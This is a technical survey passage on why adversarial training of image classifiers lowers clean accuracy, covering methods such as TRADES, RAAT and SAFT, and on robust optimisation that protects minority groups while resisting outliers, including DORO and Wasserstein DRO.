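One explanation is that the most accurate classifier depends on clues that an attacker can easily change. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that this can happen, using an invented distribution with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

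- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and variance 1

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature carries almost no information about the class, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

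An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes them look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The classifier that uses their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

No classifier can have the best of both. In clean data, the strong and weak features disagree in about 5% of cases, and the weak ones are right. After the attack, they disagree in about 95% of cases, and the strong one is right. The inputs look the same in both situations, so the classifier must treat them alike. With 99% clean accuracy, it can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of the disagreements, which gives a robust accuracy of at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

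robust accuracy ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × clean error

In the paper's example, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. Unlimited data would not remove this trade-off. The paper also proves that, for a linear classifier with a standard loss, adversarial training finds the 95% solution, while ordinary training produces a classifier with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy.

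A network that gets part of its accuracy from fragile clues will lose that part when adversarial training makes it stop using them, even if an accurate and robust classifier exists. People recognise photographs accurately and don't notice small adversarial perturbations, which suggests that such a classifier is possible. But Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than trained networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile clues that people ignore.

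### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images resemble this distribution. If two images of different classes lay within 2ε of each other, an attacker with limit ε could turn both into the same picture, and no classifier could label both correctly. They therefore measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, taking distance as the largest difference in any pixel.

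| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Distance needed (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, once a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images are set aside.

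If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists for attacks of size up to r. It assigns each input to the class whose region is nearest. An attack of size r leaves the input at most r from its own class and at least r from any other, so the prediction doesn't change. This argument doesn't apply to the Tsipras distribution because its classes overlap. The strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, and the Gaussian features can take any value in either class.

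The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that it can be found from a training set. The classifier in the proof uses the whole region that each class occupies, whereas a training set of 50,000 images is only a sample of those regions. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every training image, yet closer to a cat than to any dog. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution.

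Some permitted perturbations may also change an image's correct label. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) cites an earlier scaling study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people. If the original labels are no longer right for those images, a classifier can't be expected to achieve both robust and ordinary accuracy.

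Yang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.5% of the test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 points under ordinary training. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. Since both rose, the network trained without dropout was inside the Pareto frontier, and some of its lost accuracy was avoidable. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points, but robust accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

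### Too little data for a complicated rule

A correct robust rule can be harder to learn than a rule that is merely accurate. Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this with a staircase-shaped function. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the target equals the input. A few inputs lie slightly to either side of a whole number, and their target is that whole number. The function is therefore flat around each whole number and jumps in between.

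A straight line fits nearly all the data, and ordinary training finds it from a few examples. Adversarial training requires the same output everywhere near each training point, so it must fit a staircase instead. With 40 examples, it fits steps where it has data and predicts poorly elsewhere. With 25,000, it recovers the full staircase and has a lower error than ordinary training. The loss is convex, so poor optimisation cannot explain the higher error with 40 examples. When the true function is a flat line, which is both simple and robust, adversarial training has the lower error at every sample size.

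*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows that adding even a perfectly labelled training example can raise average error. Suppose the target is linear in three features with true parameters (1, 0, θ₃), and the only training example is (0, 0, 1). Many parameter settings fit it, and the learner takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0, θ₃). Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, forces the first two parameters to sum to 1, and the smallest solution sets each to ½. This moves the first parameter closer to its true value and the second further away. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. If both have a variance of 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5.

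If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because data are scarce, more data should shrink the loss. On subsets of CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew. But Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement on MNIST to a different starting point for training, which let them optimise their network better. The disagreement on CIFAR-10 is unresolved. Neither team could go beyond that dataset's 50,000 labelled training images, so the claim that the gap would close completely is an extrapolation.

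Robust self-training offers a better test because it adds unlabelled images. An ordinary network learns from the labelled data and assigns labels to a large unlabelled set. A second network then trains on both sets and learns to give the same answer when an input is perturbed. The ordinary network's labels show the second network the overall shape of the rule, which it would otherwise have to guess from a few labelled examples. For linear regression without noise, the 2020 paper proves that this method reaches the lowest possible robust error with no increase in clean error. On CIFAR-10, with extra images from the Tiny Images collection, it improved clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled set, with the largest gains at the smallest sizes.

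The extra images seem essential. When Yang and colleagues ran robust self-training on the labelled images alone, clean accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.6% but robust accuracy fell from 43.5% to 40.9%.

These experiments make it unlikely that all of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is inherent, because changing the data can raise ordinary and robust accuracy together. Some of the loss may still be inherent. Both of the 2019 networks classified all their training images correctly, and the adversarially trained one did so even under attack. But networks this large can also memorise random labels, so a perfect training score doesn't prove that a rule exists that is equally good on new images.

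### Which classes pay

An average loss of eight points can include a much larger loss in a single class. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that researchers found differences between classes in both clean and robust accuracy, specifically in adversarially trained models. It also reports that another team argued that adversarial training tends to create severe disparities between groups of data.

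The earlier example with two Gaussian classes shows one way adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose an attacker can move x by 0.3 in either direction. For the learner, this effectively moves the class centres from −1 and +1 to −0.7 and +0.7. When classes are harder to tell apart, a learner that minimises average error gives more weight to how common each class is, so the best cut moves from 1.10 to 1.57.

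| | Ordinary training (cut at 1.10) | Adversarial training (cut at 1.57) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, common class | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Clean error, rare class | 53.9% | 71.5% |
| Clean error, overall | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Error under attack, overall | 9.8% | 9.1% |

Overall clean error rises by 0.6 points, while accuracy on the rare class falls by 17.6 points. The class-minimax rule would move the decision threshold the other way, to 0. Two minimax methods can therefore move the threshold in opposite directions on the same data, and adversarial training may produce a classifier that is less accurate on a minority class than ordinary training would.

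The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so class frequency can't explain a disparity in accuracy between them. A likely cause is that some classes resemble each other more than the rest do, and the attack makes the model confuse those classes first. The natural response is to give the weaker classes more weight, but the research summarised in *A.I. Robustness* found that adaptive class weights reduced overall performance.

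### The size of the loss across 186 models

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust model with older robust models, which doesn't show how much accuracy on ordinary inputs is lost by making a model robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares all 186 models in four sections of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The last three columns give the mean shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points, against three ordinary models: one with the same or a similar architecture, one with exactly the same architecture, and the best of any kind.

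| Dataset and attack limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Same or similar architecture | Exactly the same | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
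| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The architecture-matched figures are the fairest measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models also differ in design. The mean loss is 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, or 4.0 to 14.0 where the architecture is identical. Identical matches exist for only 90 of the models, ten of them for CIFAR-100, so the 14.0 figure is based on few cases. Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the mean in the table is 87.5% and the text gives 93.6% for the most robust model.

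Even matched pairs differ in more than the training objective. About a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-100, and for CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, were trained on additional data, which probably makes the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. The reference accuracies come from published papers and model collections, so the training recipes differ too.

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10, and they are the same size, but it has ten times as many classes and the matched loss is about twice as large. Both main explanations predict this, because a hundred classes must lie closer together than ten and each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000.

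The models date from 2018 to 2024, and the loss in clean accuracy shrank over that time. On ImageNet, mean clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for the robust models of 2019 to 77.4% for those of 2024, though better architectures account for some of the rise. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model.

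### Setting the balance with TRADES

Plain adversarial training never shows the network an unaltered image. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, brings the clean images back and makes the balance adjustable. It starts from the fact that robust error is the sum of two parts: the clean error, and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until an allowed perturbation changes its answer. TRADES gives each part its own term:

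minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ { ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + β max over δ in S of KL( p(xᵢ) ‖ p(xᵢ + δ) ) }

Here p(x) is the class probabilities that the network assigns to x, and the KL divergence measures how much the perturbation changes these probabilities. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training. A larger β puts more weight on giving the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of an image, whether or not that answer is right.

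Yang and colleagues compared several values of β, with a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
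| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 3 improves both clean and robust accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.0. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving robust accuracy. Raising β therefore doesn't always trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, and someone who sets it without checking both may lose clean accuracy and gain no robustness.

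TRADES doesn't always beat plain adversarial training on clean accuracy either. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for both methods, using the smaller ResNet-18 network and the stronger AutoAttack. TRADES reached 79.7% clean and 47.6% robust accuracy, while plain adversarial training reached 82.9% and 46.7%.

### Mixing two classifiers

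Another approach keeps an ordinary classifier and a robust one side by side and averages their probabilities:

p_mix(x) = (1 − m) p_ordinary(x) + m p_robust(x)

On a clean image the ordinary classifier is usually right and confident, so it can correct the robust one's hesitant mistakes. Under attack, the worst it can do is put all its probability on a single wrong class. The mixture still gives the right answer if

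m × (robust classifier's lead for the right class) > 1 − m

With m = 0.6, the robust classifier must lead the wrong class by more than 67 percentage points, and with m = 0.8 by more than 25. The mixture therefore keeps the robust classifier's protection only on images where that classifier is confident.

MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, needs no further training. It passes the classifiers' scores through nonlinear functions before mixing them, which can widen the robust classifier's margin where it is already confident. Bunzel found that, among the 98 CIFAR-10 models with the per-pixel limit, it came closest to the best ordinary model, with a clean accuracy of 95.2%, 4.3 points lower. *VanillaBench* does not list its robust accuracy separately, so the benchmark does not show how much protection the method gives up for this accuracy. The method also has to run two networks on every input.

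### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work concentrates on the examples nearest the decision boundary. Wang and Liu compared how much an attack changes a network's class scores on images where it succeeds and on images where it fails. In adversarially trained networks, the scores changed less where the attack succeeded. They conclude that training pushed too hard for constant scores on these images and left the boundary in the wrong place. Many earlier methods assume instead that adversarial training fails on hard examples because the network has not learned them well enough. A simpler possible explanation for Wang and Liu's result is that when a network is unsure about an image, its top class leads by only a little, so a small change in the scores is enough to overturn it.

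RPAT adds a penalty to the usual adversarial loss. The penalty encourages the network's scores to change half as much at the midpoint between the clean and attacked images as they do at the attacked image. The scores can then change in response to a perturbation, as long as they change steadily and the predicted class stays the same.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, give more direct evidence that some of the lost accuracy does not improve robustness. They identified the training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack at a tenth of the usual strength could make it misclassify. Weakening or removing the training perturbations on these images left robustness almost unchanged. Clean accuracy varied, and a suitable small perturbation improved it. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images severely reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT,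 uses small perturbations for images near the decision boundary. It also makes two altered versions of each image, attacks both, and requires the prediction for a blend of the attacked pair to match the blend of the predictions for the originals.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, October 2026) presents SAFT, a method that starts from a network that already has high clean accuracy. SAFT runs one round of adversarial training to find the 5% of parameters with the largest gradients, then trains only those and leaves the rest as they were.

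The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, which can change each pixel by at most 8/255. The ResNet-18 and ViT-B rows aren't comparable because ViT-B is larger and was pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network | Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 25.0% |
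| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 55.4% | 24.5% |
| ResNet-18 | RPAT (2025) | 83.2% | 48.0% | 58.2% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT (2026) | 83.7% | 47.9% | 58.5% | 25.7% |
| ViT-B | Adversarial training | 85.0% | 41.2% | 64.1% | 22.6% |
| ViT-B | SAFT (2026) | 82.6% | 41.6% | 62.6% | 21.8% |

RAAT improves on plain adversarial training in all four columns, and RPAT does so in three, so plain adversarial training loses some accuracy unnecessarily. The recovered amount is small. Relative to Bunzel's figure of 93.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT reduces the loss of clean accuracy from 10.1 points to 9.3.

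SAFT, which retrains only a few selected parameters, saves memory, but leaving the rest of the network unchanged evidently doesn't preserve its accuracy on clean images. Before any adversarial training, ViT-B classified 96.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Retraining every parameter lowered that by 11.2 points, and retraining only the selected ones lowered it by 13.7. The loss function mattered more. Wang and colleagues got 87.0% clean and 41.0% robust accuracy from the same sparse training when they replaced the plain objective with TRADES.

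## Can training ignore outliers without ignoring minorities?

Unlike adversarial training, CVaR and χ²-DRO give extra weight to high losses, whether these come from wrong labels or from a neglected minority. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues, who had proposed DRO to protect unrecorded groups, asked whether an algorithm could protect such groups and also resist outliers. In 2021, Zhai and colleagues presented DORO as an algorithm that does both, but they also proved a limit on how well any such algorithm can do.

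### One dataset with two explanations

The proof uses a dataset that could have arisen in two different ways. Suppose a learner must choose between two classifiers. Classifier A has a loss of 0 on 98% of the examples and 4 on the other 2%. Classifier B has a loss of 0.8 on every example.

If the 2% are real people, A's average loss over the worst 5% of examples is 1.6, twice B's, so B is better. If the 2% are recording errors, A has no loss on real people, so A is better. The training data are the same either way. Whichever classifier the learner picks, its loss is 0.8 higher than necessary in one of the two cases, and more data of the same kind will not help.

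Distinguishing outliers from minorities requires outside information. The methods below use an assumed number of outliers, an assumption about how widely clean data spread, or a set of examples with trustworthy labels.

### How DORO trims and reweights

DORO assumes that a share ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution P̃ and the rest from the clean distribution P:

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃

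It then minimises the lowest DRO risk that any split of this kind allows:

minimise over θ: min over P′ of { max over Q in U(P′) of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] }, where P′ is what remains of P_train after removing a share ε

The learner picks what to remove, and the adversary can reweight only the remainder. The learner's best choice is to remove the examples with the highest losses. Training does this separately in each batch of n examples:

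1. Compute the loss on every example and sort the losses.
2. Set aside the εn examples with the highest losses, rounding down.
3. Find the threshold η for CVaR or χ²-DRO on the rest.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the resulting worst-case loss.

An example set aside in one batch stays in the dataset and counts again later if its loss has fallen. In the COMPAS experiments, however, Zhai and colleagues permanently deleted examples and retrained after each round.

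The earlier dataset of 1,000 examples shows what trimming can achieve. It contains 930 ordinary examples with a loss of 0.1 each, 50 minority examples with a loss of 1 each, and 20 mislabelled examples with a loss of 4 each. The table shows the results of trimming this dataset as a single batch and then applying CVaR with α = 0.05.

| Share dropped (ε) | Minority examples dropped | Weight on minority | Weight on mislabelled | Weight on ordinary | Objective |
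|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 50 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.20 |
| 1% | 0 of 50 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.61 |
| 2% | 0 of 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 42% | 0% | 58% | 0.48 |
| 7% | 50 of 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.10 |

Dropping 2% of the examples removes exactly the mislabeled ones, and the worst 5% of those left are all minority examples. Dropping 5% also removes 30 of the 50 minority examples, and dropping 7% removes all 50. The objective falls with each row of the table, so a lower training loss doesn't indicate a better ε.

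Trimming works here because the mislabeled examples have higher losses than the minority examples, which might not be true in Waterbirds. A network that judges only by the background has the same loss on a real waterbird on land as on a landbird on land mislabeled as a waterbird. Sorting by loss would put the two kinds of example in arbitrary order, and DORO would discard some of each.

### What DORO's error bound guarantees

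Let θ̂ be the classifier that minimises the DORO version of CVaR on the contaminated data. Zhai and colleagues bound how much worse it is on clean data than the best available classifier:

CVaR(θ̂; P) − min over θ of CVaR(θ; P) ≤ C σ₂ₖ ε^(1 − 1/(2k))

σ₂ₖ is the 2k-th root of the average of ℓ²ᵏ on clean data, and measures how heavy the tail of the losses is. For k = 1, it is the root mean square loss. The constant C depends on k and grows in proportion to 1/α. For χ²-DRO the exponent is ½ − 1/(2k), with k above 1, so the error shrinks more slowly as the data get cleaner. If the losses are bounded, reducing the contamination to a quarter of its original level reduces the CVaR bound to about a quarter, but the χ²-DRO bound only to about half.

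The argument with two explanations gives a matching lower bound on the worst-case error. For some clean distribution and some outliers, every learner given only the contaminated data has an error of at least a constant times σ₂ₖ ε^(1 − 1/(2k)).

The guarantee can be weak at realistic sizes. Suppose the trained classifier's clean losses resemble those in the dataset of 1,000, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05. For k = 1, the proof gives a bound of 1.4, which is larger than the classifier's entire CVaR on clean data, 1.0. If no clean loss can exceed 1, the bound falls to 0.41, which is useful but still large.

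Zhai and colleagues note that ε only has to be at least the true noise rate, because the "outliers" in the formula may include some clean examples. The bound still holds, but it grows with ε.

The bound also applies only to the exact minimiser of the DORO risk, which is hard to find when the model is a neural network. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that the batch-by-batch algorithm has no error bound of its own, so nobody knows whether it comes close to that minimiser.

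### DORO on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues compared DORO with ERM and ordinary DRO, tuning α and ε for the highest worst-group accuracy. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Accuracy | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Average | 69.3 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| COMPAS | Worst group | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | Average | 95.0 | 82.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 | 82.2 |
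| CelebA | Worst group | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

The clearest improvement is CVaR-DORO on CelebA. It gained 10 points of average accuracy and 6 points of worst-group accuracy over CVaR, which means that much of CVaR's loss in average accuracy was unnecessary. Compared with ERM, CVaR-DORO lost 0.12 points of average accuracy for each point gained on the worst group, while CVaR lost 0.97. On the same dataset, χ²-DORO had slightly lower average accuracy than χ²-DRO and about the same worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments, the improvements over DRO are no larger than the uncertainty in the figures.

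On COMPAS, both forms of DORO beat ERM by less than half a point by discarding a fifth of every batch. With batches of 128 and α = 0.5, CVaR-DORO ignores the 25 examples with the highest losses, trains on roughly the next 52 and ignores the rest. Many of these 25 are probably defendants whose outcomes are hard to predict, not errors in the data, as with the fifth of the COMPAS data deleted in the earlier experiment.

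Trimming also made training more stable. On CelebA with ε = 0.01, the standard deviation of average accuracy during training fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for χ²-DRO. For worst-group accuracy, it fell from 21.5 to 16.8 for CVaR and from 19.1 to 13.0 for χ²-DRO, both still well above ERM's 8.6.

When Zhai and colleagues fixed α at 0.2 on CelebA and raised ε, average accuracy declined slightly while worst-group accuracy rose and then fell. Both forms of DORO did best at ε = 0.005, so the team guessed that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise. But the peak may instead mark the point where trimming begins to remove the minority, whatever the noise rate. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training portraits, so an ε of 0.01 is large enough to discard all of them.

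Even when ε matches the overall share of mislabelled examples, DORO drops too many or too few from many batches. At ε = 0.005, it drops two portraits from each batch of 400. If 0.5% of the portraits were mislabelled, about a third of batches would contain three or more of them, and DORO would keep at least one mislabelled portrait. Another 40% would contain fewer than two, and DORO would drop at least one correctly labelled portrait.

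The larger weakness is that all the figures in the table again depend on group labels to select the classifier. When Zhai and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 45.4%, against 45.8% for ERM. When they selected by the DORO loss, it was 41.3%, against 44.5% for ERM. So although DORO trains without group labels, its advantage over ERM on CelebA depended on using them to select the classifier. Hashimoto and colleagues had asked about unknown groups, so this is only a partial answer to their question.

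### Trimming when losses depend on one another

Sorting examples by loss requires each example to have its own loss. Survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death, often don't give each patient a separate loss. The widely used Cox model compares each patient who dies with everyone still under observation at that moment, so removing one patient changes the losses of others.

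An October 2026 paper, *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extends trimming to this case by reweighting examples. The learner chooses base weights q′ to lower the loss, with each at most 1/(1 − ε) times the ordinary weight. The adversary then chooses final weights q to raise the loss, with each at most q′/α. Training alternates small updates to q, q′ and the model. When the loss is a sum over examples, the procedure reduces to CVaR-DORO.

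In a simulation, 90% of the training patients came from a main group, 8% came from a minority in which one risk factor had the opposite effect, and 2% were outliers. The performance measure was the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of events the model predicts correctly (0.5 is chance). The standard Cox model scored about 0.55 on the worse-off group. With α = 0.1 and no trimming, the new method fluctuated widely during training. With trimming at ε = 0.05, it became stable and reached about 0.70.

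The next table shows results for linear models on two medical datasets with added outliers. METABRIC covers breast cancer patients, and FLC relates blood proteins to survival. Robust-Cox handles outliers but not neglected groups. The Brier score measures error in the predicted survival probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | METABRIC C-index, overall | METABRIC C-index, worst group | FLC C-index, overall | FLC C-index, worst group | FLC Brier score |
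|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Cox | 0.618 | 0.501 | 0.793 | 0.618 | 0.100 |
| Robust-Cox | 0.665 | 0.562 | 0.793 | 0.611 | 0.096 |
| χ²-DRO | 0.667 | 0.574 | 0.797 | 0.626 | 0.107 |
| Trimming and reweighting | 0.684 | 0.613 | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.119 |

On METABRIC, trimming and reweighting improved the ranking of patients both overall and in the worst group. On FLC, the gains in ranking were much smaller than the variation between runs, and the predicted probabilities became clearly less accurate. The team chose the settings using the loss in the tail of the validation data, without group labels, so the gain on METABRIC, at least, did not depend on knowing the groups.

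However, the added outliers made the test easier for the method because they were easy to tell from a neglected minority. The team took the 2% of training patients with the highest predicted risk and gave them new survival times as if their risk had been low, so their losses were extreme by construction.

### Weighting high losses mildly

Keeping α large can also limit the damage from outliers, without trimming anything. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train several networks, each on a different share δ of the highest losses in every batch. The shares run in equal steps from 50% to 100%, and the network with δ = 100% is an ordinary ERM classifier. The networks' disagreement about an input indicates how uncertain the prediction is. Wang and colleagues rule out shares below 50% because training on so few examples can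 produce large, unstable gradients.

This procedure doesn't remove wrong labels, but it limits how much weight they get. Even the strictest network gives them at most 20% of the weight if 10% of labels are wrong, and at most 40% if 20% are wrong.

The number of classes also affects how much harm label noise can do. If a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10 has 20% of its labels replaced at random by other classes, an adversary limited to δ = 50% can raise the wrong labels to 40% of the weight for a given kind of image. That 40% is spread over nine classes, at about 4% each, so the right label still leads easily with 60%. With two classes and 30% noise, the same adversary could give the wrong label as much weight as the right one. The binary benchmarks on which JTT and Group DRO collapsed are therefore a harder test of robustness to label noise than CIFAR-10 would be.

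However, mild weights give minorities only limited protection. At δ = 50%, no example can count more than twice as much as under ERM, whereas equal group weights make each waterbird on land count 21 times as much. Wang and colleagues designed the ensemble to recognise unfamiliar inputs and to decide when to withhold a prediction. It beat earlier methods of its kind at both tasks, but a model can do well at them without being highly accurate on a small group.

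### Judging outliers by their position

Some outliers stand out because they lie far from the other data, regardless of their loss. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. A few distant points can dominate this average, since moving 2% of the data by 100 units adds as much to it as moving every example by 2.

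In 2023, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, replaced it with a distance that ignores the share ε of the data that is most expensive to move. With P̂ for the contaminated data, their learner solves

minimise over θ: max over Q in G with W^ε(P̂, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

where W^ε is the new distance and G contains only distributions with limited spread. Without G, the adversary could place a share ε of the data arbitrarily far away.

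Let L be the fastest rate at which the best classifier's loss changes as an example moves, and d the number of features. If no direction in the clean data has a variance above 1, the average loss on clean data exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times

L(ρ + √(dε))

Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. But the term √(dε) grows with the number of features, d. At ε = 0.02, it is 0.2 with two features and 6.4 with the 2,048 features that a ResNet-50 image network produces. If the loss depends on only a few directions in the data, the number of those directions replaces d.

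Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection by proving that the method turns into a variant of CVaR as ρ shrinks to zero. This happens because the adversary decides which examples to discard and drops those with the lowest losses, whereas in DORO the learner decides and drops those with the highest. In the dataset of 1,000, an adversary that must discard 2% would remove 20 ordinary examples, and the weight on the wrong labels would rise slightly, from 20 in 1,000 to 20 in 980. The proof is consistent with the error bound, which allows an error of √(dε) even when ρ is zero.

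Their own method keeps contamination and shift apart. Contamination happens before training: an opponent inspects the clean sample and replaces a share ε of it with anything at all. The shift happens afterwards and moves the clean distribution P₀ by at most ρ in ordinary Wasserstein distance. For linear models with suitable convex losses, such as logistic regression, and a shift that leaves the labels alone, the adversary's part has an exact solution:

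minimise over w: E[ℓ(w; x, y)] under P₀ + ρζ‖w‖

where w is the vector of the model's parameters and ζ is the steepest slope of the loss. Protection against the shift becomes a simple penalty on large parameters.

What remains is to minimise an average over clean data that the learner can't separate from the contaminated data. Each training step needs only a weighted average of the inputs, and robust statistics offers fast ways to estimate an average when some points are corrupt. They rely on the fact that removing any small share of a well-behaved clean sample hardly moves its mean. With a sample size of roughly d/ε, the final error is at most a constant times

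‖w*‖ σ ζ √ε

where w* is the best parameter vector and σ² limits the variance of the inputs in any direction. The number of features affects the sample size but no longer the error. This is the first guarantee for DRO under contamination that comes with an efficient algorithm.

The work of Li and colleagues doesn't settle Hashimoto's question, because the shift they consider moves inputs, whereas protecting an unknown minority requires reweighting examples. They avoid uncertainty sets based on reweighting because these amplify extreme points. Their proof also counts genuine examples with unusually large features as outliers, which is harmless if those examples are scattered at random but not if they make up a group.

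### Comparing examples with a clean reference set

The most direct kind of outside information is a small reference set of examples with trustworthy labels. Jo and colleagues use such a set in POTER, the similarity-based method that performed well under label noise on Waterbirds.

For Waterbirds, the reference set consists of the 599 validation images that show a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. A network trained on other photographs turns each image into a list of features. Within each class, the method then finds the cheapest way to move the training images onto the reference images, where the cost is the squared distance between features. From the solution, it reads off a number fᵢ for each training image: the rate at which the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The weights are

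wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−fⱼ/τ)

where a smaller τ makes them more uneven. After giving the classes equal total weight and capping the largest weights, Jo and colleagues train a single network in the ordinary way.

When a landbird on land is mislabeled "waterbird", POTER compares it with the reference waterbirds on land and gives it a low weight because it looks different. A real waterbird on land gets a high weight. In the clean data, waterbirds on land received on average 10.2 times the weight they would have under equal weighting, while landbirds on land received 0.3 times.

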